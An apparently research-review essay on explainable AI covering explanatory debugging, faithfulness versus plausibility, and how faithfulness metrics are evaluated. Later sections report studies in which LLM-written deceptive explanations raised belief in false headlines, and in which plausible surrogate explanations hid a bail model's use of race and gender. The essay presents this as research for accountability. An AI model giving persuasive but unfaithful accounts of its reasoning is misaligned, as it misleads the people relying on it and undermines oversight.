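The closest follow-up to EluciDebug used the same kind of classifier and the same hockey and baseball messages. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) gave 180 people a classifier that was about 76% accurate and another 180 one that was about 94% accurate. Everyone reviewed 20 messages, and half of each group saw the three most influential words highlighted in every message. People could give no feedback, correct or confirm the predicted topic, or name three words the classifier should use.

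The researchers applied the feedback only after the study. For the weaker classifier, labels raised average accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6%, and the suggested words raised it to 86.2%. This fits the finding from EluciDebug that a person's words can improve a classifier more than their labels. But the feedback was about as good whether or not people had seen the highlighted words, differing by less than 0.2 percentage points. In this study, people didn't need an explanation to give useful corrections, because they already knew which words relate to hockey.

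That is a limited challenge to the reasoning behind explanatory debugging. Three highlighted words are far less than EluciDebug displays, and people suggested words of their own instead of editing the explanation. They also never saw the effect of a correction, so they could not learn from it. Explanations should help most when the classifier relies on something people would not expect. EluciDebug's users removed most of its original ten words, which they could do only because the program displayed them.

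Kulesza and colleagues predicted that explanations without a way to make corrections would frustrate people. With the weaker classifier, Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while the chance to give feedback did the opposite. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on language-processing systems, therefore describes explanation without feedback as the most frustrating combination. But the two effects seem to have been independent. Explanations frustrated even people who could give feedback, and in their comments people mostly blamed the classifier's mistakes, not their inability to fix them.

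The highlighted words accurately reflected the classifier's method, but with the weaker classifier they sometimes pointed to the wrong sport. With the more accurate classifier, explanations had no clear effect on frustration, and people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who neither saw explanations nor gave feedback.

### Ignored corrections and imagined improvements

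Testing the principle that systems should honour feedback requires comparing systems that follow corrections closely with systems that don't. *Digging into User Control* (Smith-Renner, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) came close to this comparison. In the study, 100 people organised complaints about airlines using a topic model, which sorts documents into themes and represents each theme by a list of typical words. People could add words, reorder them, or merge and split themes. Each person used one of three versions of the model that looked the same but followed instructions to different degrees. On a scale where 1 means doing exactly what the user asked, two versions averaged over 0.8 and the third averaged 0.70. When people changed the order of words, the third version scored only 0.06.

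People noticed, and rated the third version 4.6 out of 7 for making the changes they had asked for, compared with 5.5 and 5.7 for the others. They also stopped work sooner with that version, perhaps because they felt the system was ignoring them. This fits Kulesza and colleagues' worry about discouraged users, which led to their principle. The evidence is indirect, because the versions also differed in speed and stability, and people did not report significantly more frustration or less trust with the third version. Of the 95 people in the final analysis, 42 complained about delays and 21 about lack of control. People undid only about 2% of their changes, though having undo may still have made them more willing to experiment.

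People were much worse at judging whether their corrections had helped. In the airline study, 98% believed they had improved the model, but only 42% had, according to an automatic measure of how well the words in each theme fit together. Kulesza and colleagues' arrows address part of this problem by showing what each correction changed.

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found the same kind of illusion in a system that never changed. It sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks and displayed the five words that had supposedly mattered most. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the system's predictions and rated its words, and some also replaced the words with better ones. Those who gave feedback had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while the system supposedly learned from it.

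In two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, the kind of feedback made no significant difference to trust or to how accurate people thought the system was. All the groups, including those who gave no feedback, came to believe that the system was getting more accurate. In an experiment with images, however, people who corrected the boxes that a system had drawn around objects trusted it less than people who didn't, and everyone thought it was getting worse. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting plain errors draws attention to them, whereas choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. People in both cases couldn't tell from the predictions alone that nothing had changed. This is a good reason to display the effects of a correction, although the experiments did not test a display like EluciDebug's.

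## What faithfulness and plausibility mean, and how faithfulness is measured

Kulesza and colleagues could compare EluciDebug's explanations with the classifier's formula, term by term. A neural network with millions of weights has no formula short enough to read, so researchers need another way to tell whether an explanation of it is true. Many start from two definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing software.

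Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Neither guarantees the other, because faithfulness depends on the model and plausibility on the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate program trained on human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. It learns to write what a person would say, but nothing in its training ties the text to how the model reached its decisions.

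Faithfulness overlaps with soundness and completeness. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) compares several surveys, two of which treat soundness and completeness as the two parts of fidelity, a common synonym for faithfulness. But a sound explanation can still be unfaithful. Suppose EluciDebug explained a prediction only by pointing out that "puck" is more common in the hockey folder. If the size of the folder had determined the prediction, the explanation would be true but would not give the actual reason. Work on heat maps also uses "completeness" in a narrower sense, meaning that the importance scores of all the features add up to the model's output, measured from some starting point.

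### Four combinations

Suppose a classifier has put a message in the hockey folder, and an explanation highlights the word that supposedly decided it:

| What decided the prediction | What the explanation highlights | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Puck" | "Puck" | Yes | Yes |
| A name in the sender's signature | "Puck" | No | Yes |
| A name in the sender's signature | The name | Yes | No |
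| "Puck" | "The" | No | No |

Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the most dangerous kind, because the reader has no reason to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation, which the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may decide whether the defendant goes free based on reasons the model never used.

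The faithful explanation that highlights the name looks absurd because the classifier's reasoning is absurd. The classifier may have learned the name from one person who wrote often about hockey, and it will misclassify what she writes about baseball. Someone correcting the classifier needs to know this, and a program that displayed only sensible-looking words would hide it.

Dembinsky and colleagues point out that someone who sees a strange heat map can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. A sensible heat map is ambiguous too, because a bad explanation method can happen to produce a reassuring picture of a bad model.

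### An explanation that helps and is false

Jacovi and Goldberg's main warning is that an explanation can help people judge a model's answers even when it misrepresents the model's reasons. In their thought experiment, a heat map colours the words of a text by their supposed importance, but it highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones.

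Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), treats this kind of help as a third quality, utility, separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that utility is worth measuring for some purposes, but they object to treating it as evidence of faithfulness. Any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve people's performance, even if the explanations are unfaithful.

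They also exclude people's opinions of an explanation. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write correct explanations in advance for a program to learn from. Comparing a model's explanation with one written by a person only shows whether the model seems to reason as people think it should, and an explanation must also cover the cases where it doesn't. Despite this advice, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of language models' written reasoning, relies on experts to label each example as faithful or unfaithful.

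The argument still allows some tests that involve people. Jacovi and Goldberg mention, and don't object to, a test in which people see an input and an explanation and guess the model's decision. But their own heat map could pass this test if there are only two possible answers, because a person who knows the right one can work out from the highlighted commas that the model chose the other. Asking people to predict the model's decisions on other inputs would prevent this, because random words and commas wouldn't help them do so.

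### Three assumptions behind the tests

Since nobody can look up a model's true reasoning, researchers test for properties they expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests to three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing.

One test of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions can't be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this idea in 2019 to examine attention, the weights that a language model gives to different words as it processes them. Many people had read these weights as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to imitate another model's predictions while producing different attention weights.

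Only one of the assumption's two claims is safe. Models that reason identically must make the same predictions, so a surrogate whose predictions differ from the original's must misdescribe it. But models that make the same predictions may reason differently. If two words always occur together, a model that gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.3 makes the same predictions as one that gives them 0.3 and 0.5. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses similar pairs of models. An explanation method that correctly reported the different weights would fail the test. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a better test. If the explanations name a different top feature for each model, each model should react more strongly than the other to changes in its own top feature.

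**Another test assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.** A researcher changes an input slightly, for instance by adding a constant to every pixel of an image, and checks that the explanation stays the same as long as the decision does. This test can also fail a truthful explanation. If "puck" is replaced with "goalie" in a message, a classifier may still choose hockey but for a different reason, so a truthful explanation would change. The test is also hard to apply to text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. And it would pass a method that produced the same heat map for every input.

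A heat map that gives each word its own score relies on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. This is exactly true of naive Bayes, which multiplies together one factor for each word. It is false of a model in which the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" comes before it. Sun's thesis gives an example from fact-checking, where a name in a claim matters because the same name appears in the evidence. Separate scores for the two occurrences cannot show that the match between them matters.

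Jacovi and Goldberg thought that researchers were using these assumptions unproductively. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will always diverge from the model on some inputs. Many studies had found such counterexamples and concluded that a method was "not faithful". They called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for measures of how faithful a method is, so that researchers could tell when it is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be reliable for models that judge the sentiment of film reviews but not for models that answer questions, or reliable only for some kinds of input. Jacovi and Goldberg held models designed to be readable to the same standard, since attention had also seemed self-explanatory until researchers tested it.

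*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a graded definition, in which an explanation is faithful with respect to a particular set of changes to the model's inputs or internal states and a margin of error. The explanation's scores must predict the effects of those changes to within the margin, and training must have prepared the model for them.

### Agreement and erasure

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations and sorted the metrics in them into 41 groups, not all of which concern faithfulness. Most tests of faithfulness follow one of a few procedures.

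The simplest measure of faithfulness applies when the explanation is a surrogate model. The researcher runs the surrogate and the original on inputs that neither has seen and counts how often they agree. If the models sort messages into folders and agree on 950 of 1,000 messages, the surrogate's fidelity is 95%. The researcher also needs a baseline for comparison, because if the original puts 90% of messages in one folder, a surrogate that always picks that folder scores 90%. Even perfect agreement would not show that the surrogate makes its predictions in the same way as the original.

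Erasure tests a list of highlighted features by removing them. DeYoung and colleagues gave it its best-known form in two formulas, where the score is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full input:

comprehensiveness = score for the full input − score without the highlighted words

sufficiency = score for the full input − score with only the highlighted words

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is good because it means those words were almost enough by themselves.

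Take a naive Bayes classifier with two folders of equal size and a message containing three words that it uses. "Puck" is nine times as likely in hockey messages as in baseball messages, "goalie" is four times as likely, and "team" is equally likely in both. The odds for hockey are 9 × 4 × 1, or 36 to 1, which is a probability of 0.973. Five possible explanations score as follows:

| Highlighted words | Score without them | Score with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
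|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Puck" | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.073 |
| "Goalie" | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.073 | 0.173 |
| "Team" | 0.973 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.473 |
| "Puck" and "goalie" | 0.500 | 0.973 | 0.473 | 0.000 |
| All three | 0.500 | 0.973 | 0.473 | 0.000 |

Both measures correctly rank "puck" above "goalie" and "goalie" above "team". But highlighting all three words scores as well as highlighting only the two that matter, even though it falsely implies that "team" matters too. Erasure can show that an explanation is incomplete, but it is poor at detecting unsound additions, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of the same length.

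"Puck" is the strongest evidence in the message, but on its own it also scores just 0.173 for comprehensiveness, because "goalie" is enough to keep the prediction at 80%. Any single word seems to matter less as the evidence becomes more redundant.

For images, researchers often erase pixels in steps. A deletion test first removes the pixels ranked most important by the explanation and plots the model's score as it falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

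All these tests have to replace what they erase with something else. A photograph with squares blacked out is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. The choice of replacement can change the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the replacement. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), replacing the erased words with a standard placeholder lowered comprehensiveness because it was unfamiliar to the models.

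One remedy, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), is to train a new model on images with the supposedly important pixels removed. If the new model does badly, those pixels presumably carried the information. But the shape of the gaps can reveal what was in the picture. The test also examines a different model from the one being explained.

### Random weights and internal states

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. The researcher makes a heat map for an image, replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, and makes another heat map for the same image. The random model has learned nothing, so if the two maps look alike, the first can't have depended on anything the original model had learned. A method that only traced the outlines of objects would fail this test, however convincing its maps looked.

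Adebayo and colleagues applied this check in 2018, along with a version that randomizes the training data. Many of the techniques they examined were insensitive to both changes, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). Later researchers often use a milder version, which adds random noise to the model's layers and measures how much the heat map changes. The check can only rule methods out. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because the pattern would change whenever the weights did.

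Researchers can test an explanation of what happens inside a model by switching off or amplifying one internal component and comparing the change in the model's output with the change the explanation predicts. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for a diagram of the influences between components of an image generator. The diagram came from a surrogate, where its predictions would hold by definition, so the researchers switched off the components in the original model.

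Such a test can assess separately whether an explanation gets a feature's importance and the direction of its effect right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's output among its features by averaging each one's effect over many combinations of the others. The researchers adjusted 116 internal features one at a time and compared the effects with SHAP's scores. In the simpler of the two set-ups, the scores correlated weakly with how much a feature mattered (0.26) and almost not at all with whether it pushed the output up or down (−0.05). The weights of a simple classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

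Intervening on a model's internal states examines its reasoning more directly than erasing words does, but it has the same problem. Forcing a component to an unusual value can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

### Testing the tests

A test of faithfulness can be wrong, and for most models nobody knows the correct explanation to check it against. The survey that reported on random weights also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd heat map that outscored leading methods on existing metrics. Checking the tests more systematically requires cases where researchers know in advance which explanation is better.

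*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) created such cases by taking heat maps from established methods and replacing parts of each map with random noise, in steps of a fifth, from none to all. The noisier maps should be worse explanations, so a good test should rank them lower. The paper also proposed its own test, F-Fidelity, which first trains a copy of the model further on randomly masked inputs, so that it can handle inputs with missing parts. The test then never removes more of an input than was masked in that training.

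The table gives the results for tests that remove the most important pixels. A score of −1 means the test ranked the heat maps in exactly the right order, and +1 means it ranked them in reverse.

| Heat maps and images | Ordinary erasure | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, CIFAR-100 | +0.81 | +0.99 | −0.60 |
| GradCAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | +0.63 | −1.00 |
| SmoothGrad Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
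| SmoothGrad Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |

In the first row, both established tests scored noise above the original explanation. But ordinary erasure ranked heat maps from the same method almost perfectly on another set of images, so success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. The opposite procedure, which keeps the important pixels and removes the rest, ranked the explanations correctly in all four cases, and ordinary erasure made no mistakes on a set of short texts labelled by sentiment. The known ranking depends on the original heat maps being good, because adding noise to a useless explanation can't make it much worse.

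Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found another way to know in advance whether an explanation is faithful, this time for explanations in words. They gave two copies of a language model different false facts, usually in the prompt. For example, they might tell one copy that Berlin is the capital of France and the other that London is. Both copies should then answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, although it is equally implausible for both. A good test of faithfulness should give it a higher score for the first copy.

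Most of the tests alter a model's written reasoning and measure how its confidence in the answer changes. Choosing at random would be right half the time. The table shows how often five tests preferred the faithful explanation, in two of the four tasks and with two small models:

| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 82% | 28% | 43% | 27% |
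| Cut the reasoning short | 75% | 42% | 47% | 29% |
| Insert a mistake | 49% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
| Reword the reasoning | 56% | 56% | 61% | 58% |
| Compare the input words behind the reasoning and the answer | 56% | 60% | 54% | 51% |

No test beat chance across every task and model. Rewording was the most reliable test, doing significantly better than chance in five of eight measurements, though never by much. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked well for one model's facts but did worse than chance for the other's.

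Some still lower scores in the study are partly due to the scoring method. Tests that record only whether the answer changed often can't separate the two explanations, and ties counted as failures. On the task where the graded version of the dots test reached 82%, the yes-or-no version rated the faithful explanation higher less than 1% of the time. The false facts also didn't always change the models as intended. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was the more predictable of the two for each model. This was nearly always true for the fact-checking task but less than half the time for a task about analogies, so the analogy results deserve little weight.

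Researchers can also check explanations directly against a known cause instead of using metrics. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave language models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as one placing the headquarters of a Welsh football club in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have taken it from the passage, so a faithful explanation should highlight the passage. They tested four explanation methods on five models. A method based on knowledge of the models' internal workings did best, while widely used methods based on gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word) were of little use. All four became less accurate as passages grew longer, and when there were two passages, they favoured one position over the other. This kind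 of test gives firmer evidence than an erasure score, but it covers only cases where the answer can have come from one place.

### Why the tests disagree

Faithfulness metrics also disagree with each other when the true explanation is unknown. In *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, five faithfulness metrics ranked explanations in much the same way, another correlated with them only moderately (about 0.5 to 0.65), and two showed no correlation with the rest. The agreement among the five is only weak evidence that they are right, since metrics that share a weakness will make the same mistakes. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do well on one of four tests that alter the models' reasoning. This improved their score on another of the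 four in only 45 of 72 cases with one set of questions and 51 of 72 with a second set. If the tests measured a single property, improvements should carry over more often.

Some of this disagreement is error, as the experiments with known answers show. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of it would remain even if every test worked perfectly, because the tests measure different things. They prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures how inaccurately an explanation's importance scores predict the changes in output when the input changes.

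Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same words differently. Suppose a model recognises the hockey term "power play" but ignores "power" and "play" when they occur apart. Its score for a message containing "power", "play" and "puck" is 0.93. Removing "power" lowers the score to 0.60, while removing "puck" lowers it only to 0.90, so "power" has the higher comprehensiveness. But "puck" alone scores 0.60 and "power" alone 0.50, so "puck" does better on sufficiency. Both results are correct. Highlighting a word doesn't show whether removing it would lower the score substantially or whether the word alone would produce a high score.

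This disagreement could not occur with the naive Bayes classifier in the earlier example. Each word contributes separately to its output, so the words whose removal changes the output most are also the words that have the most effect on their own. The disagreement appears when the third of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions fails, as it does for most modern models.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a real requirement but an incompletely specified one, and that what counts as faithful must depend on how the explanation will be used. They examine the notices American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Official guidance allows lenders to identify these reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below those who only just passed. The two comparisons can yield different reasons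 for the same refusal, and both sets of reasons can be accurate.

In explanatory debugging, Alice reads the explanation in order to change the classifier, so she needs to know what it will do if she lowers the weight of "Bob" or removes the word. The most important tests for her make such a change in the original model and compare the result with what the explanation led her to expect.

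## Reasons to require faithful explanations

There are four reasons to require faithful explanations. The first is control. Alice needs a faithful explanation because she intends to act on it. People also need to be able to notice a model's mistakes and challenge its decisions. Finally, a false explanation lets whoever runs a model hide what it does.

### Acting on an explanation

People use explanations to decide what to change in a model, its training data or their own lives. The change will work as intended only if the explanation correctly identifies what the model responds to. If this is right, an explanation meant to guide action must be faithful to the model, however sensible another explanation might sound.

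*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender whose explanation cites "employment stability" although its model does not use that factor. An applicant who believed the explanation might stay in a job for years to improve her chances and then be refused again. Unfaithful explanations can also mislead developers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that when a model misclassifies a text, an explanation that highlights words should show whether the model relied on the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. These faults need different repairs, so a developer misled by the highlighting may try to fix the wrong fault.

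A judge who combines a model's risk score with her own knowledge of a case needs to know what the score covers. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The score does not include the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who thought the score already included the seriousness of the crime might not consider it at all.

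An opponent can accept both premises and still deny that people need to know how a model reaches its decisions, because to act well they only need to know what effect a particular change would have. For example, the counterfactual explanation "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan" can be exactly right without describing any of the model's calculation.

This objection limits the argument but doesn't refute it. The statement about debt still has to be true of the model, and the lender can check it by running the model again with the lower figure. But the statement covers only one change, so the applicant doesn't learn whether a higher income would have worked as well, or whether paying off $1,000 will still be enough if her rent goes up. An explanation therefore has to describe more of the model when its user might want to change more things. Alice can edit any word,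 so an explanation for her has to describe nearly all of the model.

### Noticing mistakes

People also read explanations to decide whether to accept a model's answer. An explanation helps them decide only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong. If developers optimize explanations to be convincing, wrong answers will come with convincing explanations too, and readers can no longer use the explanations to spot them.

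Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility, which they describe as an aim of whoever gives the explanation rather than a quality of the explanation itself. People explain things for several purposes, including to teach, to assign blame and to persuade. Someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it was correct, even if it was. Developers who pursue plausibility therefore have a goal that users don't share. When the model is wrong, a persuasive explanation turns what could have been an innocent mistake into something more like a lie. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility is "an ethical issue".

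Several experiments support the premise that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong answers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports one by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants. Participants who saw an explanation with each of a model's recommendations were more likely to accept the recommendations, even wrong ones, though people and the model together still did better than the model alone.

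Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 questions from a standard test of knowledge and reasoning, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers chose each answer first and then had a language model write a justification for it in a set style, for instance with citations or with flattery. Participants rated how far they trusted each answer, from 1 to 7, and said what their rating was based on:

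| Basis of the rating | Share of ratings, wrong answers | Share of ratings, right answers | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| The person's own knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

In Fan and colleagues' study, people who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. Those who relied on their own knowledge could tell them apart to some extent, but someone who already knows the subject needs an explanation less. People trusted wrong answers to easy questions about a point less than wrong answers to hard ones. The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. The researchers had already removed the explanations that looked least trustworthy,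 so the results show what a careful deceiver could achieve, not how convincing a typical wrong explanation is.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict on each and could revise their rating. About half saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", and the others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. Half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than wrong verdicts alone did.

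Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this is because false stories are more novel and emotional. Another possible cause is that people were often right to begin with, so an honest explanation gave them less reason to change their minds. The preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. This is consistent with the finding that knowledge protects people, because feeling knowledgeable about a topic is different from knowing the answer to a question.

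The explanations in both experiments gave reasons for claims about the world, such as why a headline is true, rather than describing how a model reached its verdict. Martens and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions, "Why did the system deny me credit?" and "Why am I not creditworthy?" People easily mistake an answer to the second for an answer to the first.

Neither experiment included a faithful explanation of a wrong answer, so neither shows that people would have done better with one. They might not have, since many people in the experiment with wavy lines and heatmaps did little better than guessing even when the heatmap was fully correct. A plausible argument at least contains claims that readers can check, and Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations were less effective at promoting false headlines when their reasoning was logically invalid.

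Checking an explanation can't reveal a fault in the model if the explanation never mentions it. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which marked the type of X-ray machine on some images. A faithful explanation would have pointed to that word, and anyone could have seen that something was wrong. An explanation trained to look like a radiologist's would have pointed to the lungs. Faithfulness gives people a chance to notice such faults, but it helps less when a model has learned a false fact.

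### Challenging a decision

Someone who challenges a decision usually attacks the reasons for it. Jacovi and Goldberg write that if a model highlights words as the basis for its decision, a person can object that it wrongly ignored another part of the text, or that the highlighted part should have led to a different result. Both objections depend on the highlight being faithful, because otherwise the person can refute the stated reason without addressing the real one.

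A model's actual reasons matter even when the fault is as trivial as a typing error. COMPAS calculates a score from more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one. Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common and have sometimes determined bail decisions. A defendant who is given only a plausible summary of the score can't tell which entries are worth checking.

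An unfaithful explanation can also misdirect a system's critics. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias, partly because race had an effect in a simple linear model fitted to the scores. Rudin replies that the linear model doesn't show how COMPAS works. Race is correlated with age and criminal record, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so race could improve the fit of a linear model even if COMPAS never uses it. The scores may still do more harm to black defendants, but if COMPAS doesn't use race, demanding that race be removed from the formula would not help them.

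The best objection to this argument comes from how human decisions are reviewed. An appeal court asks whether a judge's stated reasons support her ruling, without trying to find out whether she made up her mind first and composed them afterwards. By the same standard, an automated decision would need good reasons, but not necessarily the ones that produced it.

The comparison with judges is weaker than it looks, because an appeal court that rejects a judge's reasons can overturn her ruling, and other judges will take note. Refuting an invented explanation of a model's output does not change the model, which will treat the next applicant the same way, and the lender can offer another plausible reason for the same refusal. Invented reasons could support a real appeal only if a person then made the decision again based on them.

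### Legal duties to give the actual reasons

When Rudin wrote in 2018, it was unclear whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required explanations of automated decisions to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU Court of Justice answered much of this question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court ruled that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

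The court said that a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be concise and intelligible enough, but that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. In the terms of Kulesza and colleagues, the court required explanations to be sound but not complete.

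American credit law takes a similar position. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. The official interpretation requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This puts faithfulness before plausibility, because the lender must disclose a factor that counted, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

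Under these duties, lenders can choose among accurate ways of identifying the principal reasons. An applicant may therefore receive true reasons and still not learn which change would most help her.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

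Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to be accurate, though an explanation that misdescribed the system's role would hardly be meaningful. The article's practical effect is uncertain for now. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and Article 86 concerns the same category of systems.

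### Hiding what a model does

The organisation that explains a model usually knows more about it than the people who read the explanation, and it may benefit from their approval. If explanations only had to be plausible, the organisation could choose the one that hid the most.

An explanation can mislead without stating anything false. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have been approved if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and requested a much smaller loan. This is true, but the lender deliberately omits that she would also have been approved if she had been a man.

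Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a misleading explanation could lead people to approve a model they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should and should not use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two favoured facts. They also wrote three sets of rules that imitated the model's decisions using different facts.

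Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of the imitations, presented as an explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's decisions | Uses race and gender | Uses jail and court record | Students who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Imitation with all four features | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
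| Imitation with none of the four | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Imitation with only the favoured features | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but a difference between 9% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning made little apparent difference. Unlike the experiments with wrong answers, this one included people who saw the truth, so it directly supports the claim that a faithful explanation can prevent misplaced trust. In a follow-up, six other students could explore the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

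The imitations worked because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even when it agrees perfectly with the model. In their example, a forbidden feature and a permitted one always have the same value.

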